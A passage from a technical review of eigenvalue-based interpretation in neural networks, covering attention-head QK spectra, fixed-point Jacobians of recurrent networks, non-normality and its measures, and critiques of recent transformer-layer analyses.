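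Softmax also makes QK eigenvalues harder to interpret, because adding the same number to all of a token's attention scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. Suppose the scores between two tokens form the matrix with rows (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), which has eigenvalues −4 and −2. Adding 4 to every score gives rows (1, 3) and (3, 1), with eigenvalues 4 and −2. The attention weights are the same, but the eigenvalue largest in magnitude has changed sign. The indirect-object study interprets a QK eigenvalue of about −17.5 as strong suppression, but the eigenvalue alone can't establish this because part of it may come from an offset that affects all tokens equally.

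### A count that is the same for every head

The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a QK matrix M are both normal, so their eigenvalues are much safer to interpret than those of M. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part also stay the same under every change of coordinates.

Unfortunately, these numbers contain no information about what a head learned. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that a head with n dimensions almost always has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues in its symmetric part, provided that n is at most half the width of the residual stream. All 9,512 heads that O'Desky examined, from 14 models, had this balance. The reason is visible in the score of a token attending to itself, which is the dot product of its query q and its key k:

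q · k = ¼‖q + k‖² − ¼‖q − k‖².

The right-hand side adds n squares and subtracts n others.

This result undermines part of the explanation in Migliarini's *The self hating attention head*, which analyzed a GPT-2 head in which "dog" attends to other animals but never to "dog". A token's score with itself depends only on the symmetric part, and Migliarini linked the low self-scores to negative eigenvalues, which made up 33 of the 64 analyzed. O'Desky points out that the analysis covered only the 64 eigenvalues largest in absolute value. In total, this head's symmetric part has 64 negative and 64 positive eigenvalues, as does that of any other GPT-2 head.

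Migliarini's intervention is better evidence than the count. Multiplying the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 or −0.5 changed the self-scores in the expected direction, as it had to, because each self-score is a sum of eigenvalues multiplied by squares. Related words also continued to score highly with each other. This second result was not guaranteed, and it suggests that the head's preference for related words does not depend on the negative directions.

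The relative size of the two parts depends on training. In each of the 14 models, between 76% and 99% of heads had a stronger symmetric part than a random head would. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) shows that training a model to use context on both sides of a token makes QK matrices more symmetric, whereas training it to predict the next token makes them directional. All 14 models were trained to predict the next token, and O'Desky notes that this result does not explain why heads in such models tend to be more symmetric than random ones.

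### Complex QK eigenvalues and position

Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, from July 2026, tests whether complex QK eigenvalues indicate what a head does. Its main measure is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute imaginary parts divided by the sum of their absolute values. This imaginary share is 0 if all the eigenvalues are real, and it averages 0.608 in Li's matched null for GPT-2 heads. The share should be less sensitive to noise than any single eigenvalue because it combines all of them.

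Li compared seven models, each using one of three ways to represent position. Models with learned positions add a trained vector for each position to the residual stream. ALiBi instead lowers each attention score by a penalty that grows with the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position. In each model, Li took the five heads that attended most strongly to the previous token and ranked them by imaginary share among all the model's heads.

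| Model | Positions | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, 25% of coordinates | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, 25% of coordinates | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE, all coordinates | 79 |

The separation is perfect, and remains so with the top one, three or ten heads. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/35 (p = 0.029), the smallest value possible with seven models. The three RoPE models also come from only two families, so testing more models would strengthen the finding more than testing more heads.

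In the RoPE models, the previous-token heads have an imaginary share of around 0.61, about the same as a random matrix, while the median over all heads is 0.40 to 0.45. Training reduced the imaginary share of most heads but left that of the previous-token heads nearly unchanged, so their high percentiles do not mean that training created complex eigenvalues in them.

The eigenvalues of M also describe a RoPE head only indirectly, because M gives the score at distance 0, where a token attends to itself, while a previous-token head attends at distance 1. Suppose RoPE rotates one pair of coordinates by θ per position, and the head rotates every query back by θ before RoPE is applied. The score of a vector with a copy of itself at distance d is then proportional to cos((d − 1)θ), which is largest at distance 1. Two such heads can prefer the previous token equally and still have different eigenvalues.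 If the pair holds two coordinates of the residual stream, M is a rotation with eigenvalues cos θ ± i sin θ. If the query and key both depend on a single direction a in the stream, M is cos θ times aaᵀ, which is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues.

For each rotating pair, Li combined the weights into a complex matrix. The real parts of these matrices contribute to M. The imaginary parts, or phase, affect the score only at nonzero distances and distinguish tokens before the current one from tokens after it. Li removed the phase from one head at a time and measured the loss on an induction task, in which the model must continue a repeated sequence.

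| Model | Loss before | Loss after removing the phase of the most affected head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each model, the most affected head was the strongest or second-strongest previous-token head. Removing the phase of almost any other head changed the loss by less than 0.01.

This is good evidence that particular heads depend on the rotary phase, but weaker evidence about the eigenvalues, because M contains only the real parts. Removing the phase stops the head from working without changing M or its eigenvalues.

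In GPT-2, which has no rotary phase, Li removed either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of each head's M. Summed over all heads, removing the symmetric part raised the loss on ordinary text 6.7 times as much as removing the antisymmetric part. However, removing the antisymmetric part of one induction head raised the induction loss from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads needed their antisymmetric part, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. For GPT-2's previous-token heads, the imaginary share added no reliable information beyond the size of the antisymmetric part.

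Li predicted that induction heads would be strongly antisymmetric, but they were more symmetric than most heads. This is probably because a previous-token head has already written each token's predecessor into the residual stream, so the induction head only has to match content.

### What happens during training

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* examined 22 saved checkpoints from each of two Pythia models to find out whether the eigenvalues change before the behavior does. At the start, all heads had the imaginary share of a random matrix. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the head that became the previous-token head raised its average attention to the previous token from 0.37 to 0.95. Over the same steps, the share of its rotary weights in the phase rose from near the lowest among the model's heads to the top tenth. Most of the drop in the other heads' imaginary share came later, as the models trained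 on about a hundred times more text.

At the checkpoints before the jump, nothing in the spectrum reliably identified which head would become the previous-token head, so these eigenvalues cannot be used as an early warning. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the phase or the behavior changed first during the jump.

Li then trained small two-layer models from scratch, with penalties that kept M symmetric or kept the phase at zero. Each sequence in the task followed its own random rule for which token comes next, so the models could succeed only by learning induction. The table gives averages over five runs.

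| Positions | Constraint | Time until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 steps |
| Learned | Symmetric M | 1,740 steps (2.9 times as long) |
| RoPE | None | 940 steps |
| RoPE | Symmetric M | 1.7 times as long as without it |
| RoPE | No phase | 1.4 times as long as without it |

Every constrained model eventually performed as well as the unconstrained ones. With the phase held at zero, the models formed a different head whose attention still peaked at the previous token. With M symmetric, the RoPE models formed a head that used the phase as fully as before, so it distinguished earlier from later tokens even though its M had only real eigenvalues.

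These experiments refute the claim that attending to the previous token requires complex QK eigenvalues, at least in small models. They also show that a trained model can depend heavily on a component it could have done without. Removing the phase after training severely impaired one head in Pythia-410m, while training without it only delayed learning.

The small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. With learned positions, the small models reached antisymmetric solutions fastest and took 2.9 times as long to reach symmetric ones, but the previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo ended up with largely symmetric profiles. In a RoPE model, looking for a high imaginary share is a quick way to shortlist heads that may select tokens by position, but a low share does not rule a head out.

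## Jacobian eigenvalues at fixed points of trained recurrent networks

Eigenvalues are better suited to explaining recurrent networks than transformers, because a recurrent network applies the same update at every step. But the update is nonlinear, so no single matrix describes it everywhere. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed finding states that the update barely changes and computing the Jacobian there, an approach that has since become common.

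### Finding the fixed points

Let F(h, u) be the state that follows state h when the input is u. The method has four steps.

1. Choose an input u and hold it constant. This is usually zero, but a network that performs its task under a constant instruction needs that instruction.
2. Run the network on its task and pick several hundred of the states it passes through as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust h to minimize q(h) = ½‖F(h, u) − h‖², half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero exactly at a fixed point.
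4. Compute the Jacobian J at each resulting point, and the eigenvalues of J.

Minimizing q finds both stable and unstable fixed points. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable ones, because the state moves away from the unstable ones.

After k steps, a small displacement d from a fixed point becomes approximately Jᵏd, which gives the usual interpretations.

| Eigenvalues of J | Interpretation |
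|---|---|
| All below 1 in absolute value | Stable: the state returns to the fixed point |
| Some above 1 in absolute value | Unstable: the state leaves along those directions |
| A real eigenvalue close to 1 | Memory |
| A complex pair at angles ±θ | Oscillation with a period of 2π/θ steps |

(Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, where 0 takes the place of 1 and the imaginary part gives the frequency.)

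Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input channels. Searching from 600 starting points, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and stored the memories, one for each combination of signs. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 had one unstable direction each and lay between the memories. When they gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state passed closer and closer to one of these 16 points before it switched to the other memory. This explanation of switching depends only on how many eigenvalues are unstable at each point, and that number stays the same unless a perturbation moves an eigenvalue across the stability boundary.

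A second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. At the fixed point for each frequency, one unstable complex pair of eigenvalues had an imaginary part that closely matched the requested frequency. The oscillating state stays far from the fixed point, so this agreement was not guaranteed. Sussillo and Barak checked the size of the terms that the linearization neglects and found that the linear term was at least twice the quadratic one on every trajectory.

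### Why eigenvalues mean more at a fixed point, and where this ends

Near a fixed point, the network repeatedly multiplies the displacement by the same Jacobian J, so the mode whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude eventually dominates, however non-normal J is. The eigenvalues also stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates. Such a change turns J into SJS⁻¹, with the same S on both sides because the state is the same before and after the update. At a state that the update changes, the two sides need different matrices, and the eigenvalues can change.

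The method's theoretical support is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites. By this theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning one where no eigenvalue of J has absolute value exactly 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover perfect memory, which is often what researchers are looking for. For example, the one-dimensional updates h − h³ and h + h³ both have eigenvalue 1 at h = 0, but a displacement of 0.1 halves in about 150 steps under the first and grows to 1 in roughly 50 under the second. The 2021 paper notes that this gap has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

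Nonlinearity matters more as the state moves away from the fixed points. For the sentiment networks described earlier, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared an LSTM with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The error after one step was around 10% of the length of the state vector. These errors accumulated over a review, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized network probably did badly because of the accumulated error, not because the task requires nonlinear computation.

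Reviews also end before one eigenvalue can dominate. The two next-slowest modes had time constants of about 100 tokens, so each still retained 17% of its initial content at the end of an average review.

An approximate description of a network's dynamics can be good enough when trials are short. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near 0 (in continuous time), which suggests that the network can store any pair of values. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points, and the state drifted slowly along the sheet in runs of 1,000 seconds. But a normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for this drift to matter.

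Changing inputs are a more serious problem, because J then differs from step to step, and the eigenvalues of several matrices do not determine those of their product. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to turn random noise into sequences that appear to jump between discrete states. Without noise, the activity always settled at a single fixed point, which suggests that there are no separate states to jump between. With noise, it followed closed orbits, slowing in regions that corresponded to different outputs and moving quickly between them. Torre and colleagues conclude that linearizing at the fixed point offers limited insight here, and they learned more from Jacobians computed at many states along the orbits.

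In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) also use eigenvalues along a moving trajectory. They study 29 networks that simulate a chaotic system by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, and use the spectral radius of J to predict how fast errors grow. They acknowledge that eigenvalues miss transient growth if J is non-normal. In some of their networks J has the form I + Δt·M, where Δt is a small time step, and they argue that such a J is close to normal because its departure from normality is of order Δt².

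However, J has the same eigenvectors as M for any Δt, and therefore the same condition numbers. A smaller Δt reduces the growth per step, but the network then needs more steps to cover the same period. The error law that Ainslie and colleagues derive applies only early in a run, while the number of steps times Δt is small.

### Errors in the weights and in the fixed point

Suppose the update is h → tanh(Wh + b). Its Jacobian is J = DW, where the diagonal matrix D contains the slopes of tanh at the current state. If the search stops at a displacement d from the true fixed point, these slopes are slightly wrong. For any smooth network, the error in J from such a displacement is approximately the second derivative of the update applied to d. For this network, the norm of the error is at most about 0.77‖W‖²‖d‖, which is 0.0017 when ‖W‖ = 1.5 and ‖d‖ = 0.001. An eigenvalue of 0.99 with κ(λ) =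 10 could then be off by 0.017, which is enough to make a slowly decaying mode appear to grow.

The search measures the speed ‖F(h, u) − h‖ rather than the distance ‖d‖ to the fixed point. To first order, F(h, u) − h = (J − I)d, so the distance can be as large as the speed times ‖(I − J)⁻¹‖, the norm of the resolvent at z = 1. This norm is 1,000 for a normal J whose eigenvalue closest to 1 is 0.999, and roughly κ(λ) times larger for a non-normal J with the same closest eigenvalue.

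Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a point if the mean squared change per unit was below 10⁻⁸, and found similar results with other thresholds. In a network of 256 units, the 10⁻⁸ threshold allows speeds up to 0.0016, so for a normal J the true fixed point could be as far as 1.6 away along the slow direction. This error matters little if J barely changes along that direction, as on a good line attractor.

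An error E in the weights changes J in two ways. It adds DE directly, and it moves the fixed point h∗ by about (I − J)⁻¹DEh∗, which changes the slopes in D. When J has an eigenvalue near 1, the factor (I − J)⁻¹ is large, so the second effect can exceed the first, and the fixed point can even disappear.

Sussillo and Barak tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights of their averaging network. If the slow points had stayed in place, the noise would typically have moved an eigenvalue by at most 0.006κ(λ). A mode with κ(λ) = 1 would still have lasted about 170 seconds, several times longer than a trial. The sheet of slow points actually stayed in approximately the same place, but the state moved faster everywhere on it and the output drifted. The average squared error was still below 0.01. The result is therefore consistent with the claim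 that the network uses a two-dimensional sheet of slow states, although the noise made the sheet a worse memory.

### Slow points that are not fixed

The search can also end at a local minimum of q where the state still moves. The gradient of q, (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, u) − h), is zero there. Since F(h, u) − h is not zero, J − I must be singular, so J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The usual formula would give an infinite memory, but this eigenvalue follows from how the search chose the point and would appear in an untrained network too.

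For example, the update h → h + a + h² has no fixed point if a is positive. The state moves slowest at h = 0, where the eigenvalue is 1 for every a. It passes through this region in about π/√a steps, or 31 steps for a = 0.01 and 314 for a = 0.0001. The remaining speed therefore determines how long the passage takes, even though the eigenvalue is the same.

Recent work still uses slow points as evidence of memory. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) starts from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods, keeps the 100 slowest of the resulting points, and averages the largest |λ| at each point. It also reports a measure of speed averaged over all the slow points. The speed is safer to interpret than |λ| when the points are not truly fixed.

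### From an eigenvalue to a time constant

The time constant τ = −1/ln|λ| is very sensitive to λ near 1.

| λ | Time constant in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 200 |

If κ(λ) = 10, a perturbation of norm 0.0005 can move an eigenvalue of 0.99 to 0.985 or 0.995, so a reported memory of 100 steps could be anywhere from 66 to 200 steps. For small errors, the relative error in τ is about τ times the error in λ. Estimating a memory of 1,000 tokens to within 10% therefore requires κ(λ)‖E‖ to be below 0.0001.

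Oscillation periods are less sensitive. A complex pair with a period of 100 steps has an angle of 0.063 radians, and an error of 0.005 in that angle changes the period by about 8%.

Even if λ is exact, transient growth can make a signal last longer than the time constant τ. The long-run response to the worst-case input after k steps is κ(λ)|λ|ᵏ, which takes τ(1 + ln κ(λ)) steps to fall to 1/e. For τ = 100 and κ(λ) = 10, this is 330 steps.

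### What networks with different architectures share

In their study of universality, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks had four architectures, one ungated and three gated, and varied in size, activation function, regularization and random seed. Two tasks, the three-channel memory and the sine waves, were Sussillo and Barak's. The third was to add up whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal selected and ignore the other.

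The shapes traced out by the activity differed systematically between architectures, but the fixed points and the transitions between them were much more alike. On the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues represented each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges, and the graphs barely differed by architecture. They excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were less than 10% of the total, but excluding them probably made the graphs look slightly more alike.

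On the adding task, every architecture had eigenvalues near 1. Networks without gates used a single mode. Its left eigenvector picked out the relevant input, and the network stored the running total along its right eigenvector. Gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over many modes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this by deleting modes from the linear approximation, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, and measuring the response to one unit of input.

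Eigenvalues this close together can be very sensitive, so it is safer to base claims about what the network stores on the combined response of the group. Interpreting individual time constants in a gated network requires more caution than interpreting the single slow mode of an ungated one.

The sentiment study tested its line-attractor interpretation in several ways that did not depend on the exact eigenvalue. The fixed points lay along a curve aligned with the output weights, and without input the state quickly slowed near one of them. The right eigenvector of the slowest mode overlapped with the curve much more than random vectors did. The same pattern appeared in four architectures and three datasets, although one ungated network also had an unstable oscillation. These results support the claim that the network accumulates evidence along a line, even if the figure of 1,000 tokens is imprecise.

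### Line attractors that appear only in the fitted network

Neuroscientists usually can't measure the connections in a brain circuit, so they often train a recurrent network to reproduce the circuit's recorded activity and analyze that network instead. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

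Qian and colleagues built two circuits (teachers) that add up an input over time. The first was a true line attractor, with symmetric connections and one eigenvalue equal to 1. The second was a feedforward chain like Goldman's, with extra connections from each pattern to the last one, and all of its eigenvalues were 0. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each teacher and fitted a linear model (the student) with five hidden dimensions.

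Both students reproduced the recordings very well, and both had one very slow mode. A common score for line attractors is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, and earlier work treats a score above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. For the chain, only the student had a line attractor. A five-dimensional student is too small to contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue.

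Qian and colleagues also derived the student's weights for linear teachers driven by noise, in the limit of unlimited data. Their formula shows the effect in a two-neuron example where the second neuron excites the first with weight 10, there are no other connections, and only the first is recorded. The teacher's matrix has rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), so both eigenvalues are 0. The formula gives the student a single weight of 100/102, or about 0.98, and a time constant 51 times that of an isolated neuron. In the teacher, the first neuron's correlation with its own past falls to 1/e after about 2.1 isolated-neuron time constants. The student's large weight comes from the hidden neuron's influence, since the first neuron has no connection to itself in the teacher. With both neurons recorded, the formula returns the correct matrix.

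If the teacher's matrix B is symmetric, the student's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the teacher's. This is because the covariance of the teacher's activity is then ½(I − B)⁻¹, and recording only some neurons cannot increase the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. The false memory in the example therefore depends on the teacher being non-normal.

A good fit to the recordings does not rule the problem out. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also warns that accurate reconstruction of neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has captured the underlying dynamics. Researchers who analyze an artificial network directly can read every unit, so they need not leave any out, but the problem can return if they reduce the activity to a few dimensions and fit a model to those.

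### A non-normal image classifier

The Continuous Thought Machine is a recurrent image classifier that updates its state over 50 internal steps, called ticks, while it attends to different parts of an image. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analyzed the published ImageNet version, which has 4,096 neurons. The network accumulates a memory of its past activity, so its update changes at every tick. Hannagan froze this memory at a chosen tick and applied the resulting update repeatedly. The state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases.

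The spectral radius of J at these fixed points had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95, so all the fixed points were stable. The operator norm had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. Hannagan compared the trained network with one that had the same trained image-processing layers but an untrained recurrent part. Training raised the median ratio of norm to spectral radius from about 7 to about 23. Part of this rise came from a fall in the spectral radius from 0.24 to 0.15, and the rest came from larger norms.

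For a smaller sample of 60 fixed points, Hannagan computed J in full and compared it with random matrices.

| Matrix | Norm ÷ spectral radius | Henrici departure |
|---|---|---|
| Ginibre | about 2 | 0.71 |
| Trained J with its entries shuffled | 13 | 0.81 |
| Trained J | 30 | 0.99 |

The shuffled matrix keeps the trained entries, including some unusually large ones, but not their arrangement. These entries alone raise the ratio from 2 to 13, and their arrangement raises it by another factor of 2.3. A reader who compared the trained matrix with only the Ginibre matrix would have attributed the whole difference to the arrangement. The untrained recurrent part already had a departure of 0.93, so most of the departure was present before training.

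Hannagan writes that the pseudospectrum of J extends well outside the unit disc, but gives no value of ε. The pseudospectrum of any matrix does this if ε is large enough. The smallest ε at which J's pseudospectrum touches the unit circle would be more informative, because it is the size of the smallest perturbation that could make the fixed point unstable.

Despite the non-normality, the spectral radius was a good guide to how much the state contracted. At each tick, the distance from the state to the previous tick's fixed point shrank to a median of 0.11 of its earlier value, and the median spectral radius at the same fixed points was 0.14. The update stretches only a few directions, and random displacements shrank to about 0.07 of their length. For a claim about a particular network, we can measure ‖Jd‖/‖d‖ for the displacements d that occur in it. Here the ratio was 0.10.

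The non-normal part has no known function in this network. Hannagan identified it as balanced amplification and tested whether it explains the waves of activity that travel across the neurons. If it did, neurons earlier in the feedforward chain of the Schur form should have become active earlier, but the correlation between position in the chain and time of activation was −0.08. In a smaller version trained on handwritten digits, J was also strongly non-normal, but its norm was always below 1, so it could not amplify anything.

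### Non-normality in models of neural data, and the missing κ(λ)

*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues, 2025) fitted recurrent networks to recordings of 7,884 neurons from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a tone and then lick left or right. Each network's weight matrix has the form UAUᵀ, where A is about 10-by-10 and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Because the same U appears on both sides, A has the same pseudospectra as the full matrix, apart from a disc around 0, which avoids the trap described earlier for low-rank products.

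These pseudospectra were broad and overlapping, and the average Henrici departure was 0.78. A complex Gaussian matrix of size 10 has a departure of about 0.67, so 0.78 alone is weak evidence that the data required non-normal connections. The perturbation experiments on the fitted networks are stronger evidence, because perturbations along the direction that best encodes the animal's choice usually faded, while perturbations of comparable size along some directions that barely encode the choice reversed it.

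Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues answer the problem raised by Qian and colleagues by noting that their fitted networks remained strongly non-normal instead of becoming line attractors. That is a reasonable answer for line attractors, but the fitted networks also settle into two stable states, one for each choice, and Qian and colleagues found that partial recording can create false stable states in nonlinear networks. The recordings provide a separate check, because on trials where the signal to respond came 0.6 seconds late, the activity had already stabilized, as the fitted network predicted.

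Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained 100-unit networks on timing and decision tasks. They interpret complex eigenvalues outside the unit circle as oscillation and a dominant real eigenvalue as ramping or decay. Networks trained on the same task could have either. Every trained network had a Henrici departure from normality above zero, and they take this as confirmation that transient amplification is possible. Networks that start from Gaussian weights already have a large departure before training, so we learn little from a nonzero value afterwards. The result is more informative for the networks that started from orthogonal weights, since orthogonal matrices are normal and any departure must therefore have come from training.

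None of these studies reports κ(λ) for the eigenvalues it interprets. Jarne and colleagues, Hannagan, and Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues give measures for a whole matrix, which cannot show whether a particular eigenvalue is reliable. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also computed pseudospectra for A, but judged the stability of the two choice states from the Jacobian, a different matrix that includes each neuron's gain.

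Computing κ(λ) for the slowest mode in the sentiment networks would have taken almost no extra work, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already scaled the eigenvectors so that κ(λ) equals the length of the left eigenvector.

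## Jacobian eigenvalues of transformer layers

Each transformer layer acts on a token's vector only once, so its largest eigenvalue cannot come to dominate over repeated steps, as it can in a recurrent network near a fixed point. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless interpret the eigenvalues at every layer of three language models as rotations.

### Computing a layer's Jacobian

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B changes a token's vector h in two steps. It normalizes h, applies attention and adds the result to h, which gives a vector m. It then normalizes m, applies the feedforward network and adds the result to m. If a′ and f′ are the derivatives of the two added terms, the chain rule gives

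J = (I + f′(m))(I + a′(h)).

Normalization divides a vector by its length (up to a constant), so making h slightly longer barely changes attention's output. This means a′(h)h is essentially zero, so h is an eigenvector of I + a′(h) with eigenvalue 1, whatever the weights are. In a recurrent network such an eigenvalue would suggest a memory, but here it would appear even before training.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) shows that a small change to the tokens changes both the contents that an attention head mixes and the weights it uses to mix them. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the effect on the weights. They ran each model on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the last token's vector at every layer. They then passed each vector through its layer with no other tokens present. A single token attends only to itself, so its attention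 weight is always 1 and the QK matrices don't affect J.

These Jacobians are exact for a one-token text, but they leave out how attention heads weight different tokens. The omitted part may be large. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Jaca and colleagues found that the norm of attention's Jacobian over a whole text was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

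Fernando and Guitchounts also computed the eigenvalues of the average of the 1,000 Jacobians at each layer, and averaging can create or destroy rotations. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−2, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, but their average is a quarter-turn, with eigenvalues i and −i. A quarter-turn to the left and a quarter-turn to the right average to the zero matrix. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared singular values in four language models and found that the average Jacobian can differ greatly from the individual ones. Their Jacobians covered the layers from the middle of each model to the last, so they probably varied more between texts than the Jacobian of a single layer does.

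### A different matrix at every layer

Let A have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let B be its transpose. Both have the eigenvalue 0.5 twice, but applying B and then A can make an input more than four times longer, because AB has rows (4.25, 1) and (1, 0.25) and eigenvalues of about 4.49 and 0.014. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) describes the same problem for systems that switch between several matrices, which can be unstable even if every matrix has a spectral radius below 1. *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, by Josić and Rosenbaum, explains how solutions in continuous time can grow even when the eigenvalues are constant and have negative real parts.

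Determinants multiply, so the product of all 4,096 eigenvalues of Llama's composed map equals the product of all the layers' eigenvalues. This determines the average logarithmic growth across all modes, but not the growth of any single mode.

*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) studies models that apply the same layer repeatedly, where eigenvalues are more informative. One of its simplified examples also applies to ordinary layers. If a layer adds a small multiple η of an antisymmetric matrix to the identity, its eigenvalues are 1 ± iηω for real numbers ω. Their absolute values are at least 1, so the layer slightly lengthens its input as it rotates it, unless normalization corrects the length. A complex eigenvalue just outside the unit circle may therefore come from the skip connection rather than from learned amplification.

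In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) instead fitted a single matrix to all the layers of a model at once. In Qwen2.5-3B, this matrix predicted each layer's output from its input with an average error of about 18%. Much of this accuracy comes from the skip connection. On five topics, predicting that each layer's output equals its input gave an error of 24.5%, compared with 19% for the fitted matrix.

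They also predicted every layer from the true previous state, so errors could not accumulate. The fitted matrix's eigenvalues give growth rates over depth only if its powers reproduce the network, and this result doesn't show that they do. Kayal and Dashti use the matrix more safely when they compare topics by the subspace that its 50 strongest modes span. When they computed this subspace from separate halves of the prompts, the halves matched about 97% of the time.

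### The fall in non-normality with depth

Fernando and Guitchounts measured self-alignment as well as the Henrici departure mentioned earlier, which fell from 0.91 to 0.47 in Llama. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance. For OLMo, they had a checkpoint from before training as a baseline.

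| Average self-alignment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Outside its abstract, the paper attributes this gradient to both architecture and training. That fits the table better than the abstract's description of the gradient as "learned rather than architectural", because self-alignment already rises with depth in the untrained network, largely because its first layer scores only 0.016.

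To see how much of the fall in departure comes from the skip connection, let R = J − I be the layer's Jacobian without that connection. Since R and J have the same N, J's departure equals R's departure multiplied by ‖R‖_F/‖J‖_F. That ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518. If both ranges refer to the same layers, R's departure fell only from about 0.94 to 0.91. The layers' additions to the residual stream are therefore about equally non-normal throughout Llama, but smaller relative to the identity in late layers.

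The same effect complicates the comparison with untrained OLMo. Training can lower self-alignment by making R larger, even without arranging the weights in any particular way. A matched null with shuffled trained weights would separate the effect of R's size from that of the weights' arrangement.

Llama's early layers are far from rotations, although Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers "near-pure rotators". A rotation is a normal matrix that stretches every direction equally, so its departure from normality is 0 and its singular values are all equal. In Llama's early layers, the departure is around 0.9 and the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. Low self-alignment means only that input and output directions are unrelated, as in a random matrix.

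The study writes κ for this ratio of singular values, which is the matrix condition number and does not measure eigenvalue sensitivity. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.000001 has a κ of a million, but its eigenvalues are perfectly conditioned. The defective matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0, 1), from the earlier comparison of measures, has a κ of only about 1.001. In Llama, κ falls from about 10⁶ in the early layers to between 10² and 10³ in the middle and then rises again. These values measure how unevenly the layers stretch their inputs.

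Neither the main text nor the appendix reports κ(V) or κ(λ). The departure of 0.94 for R guarantees only that κ(V) is at least about 3, so the reported results don't show how far the eigenvalues would have moved if the study had used another 1,000 texts.

One of its other findings avoids this problem because it uses the lengths of J's columns, each of which changes by at most ‖E‖ under a perturbation E. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the stream's coordinates into communities with correlated activity. Coordinates that link several communities had significantly longer columns than others in 24 of OLMo's 32 layers after training, and in none before. In Gemma the difference was more often reversed.

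### Do 98% complex eigenvalues show rotation?

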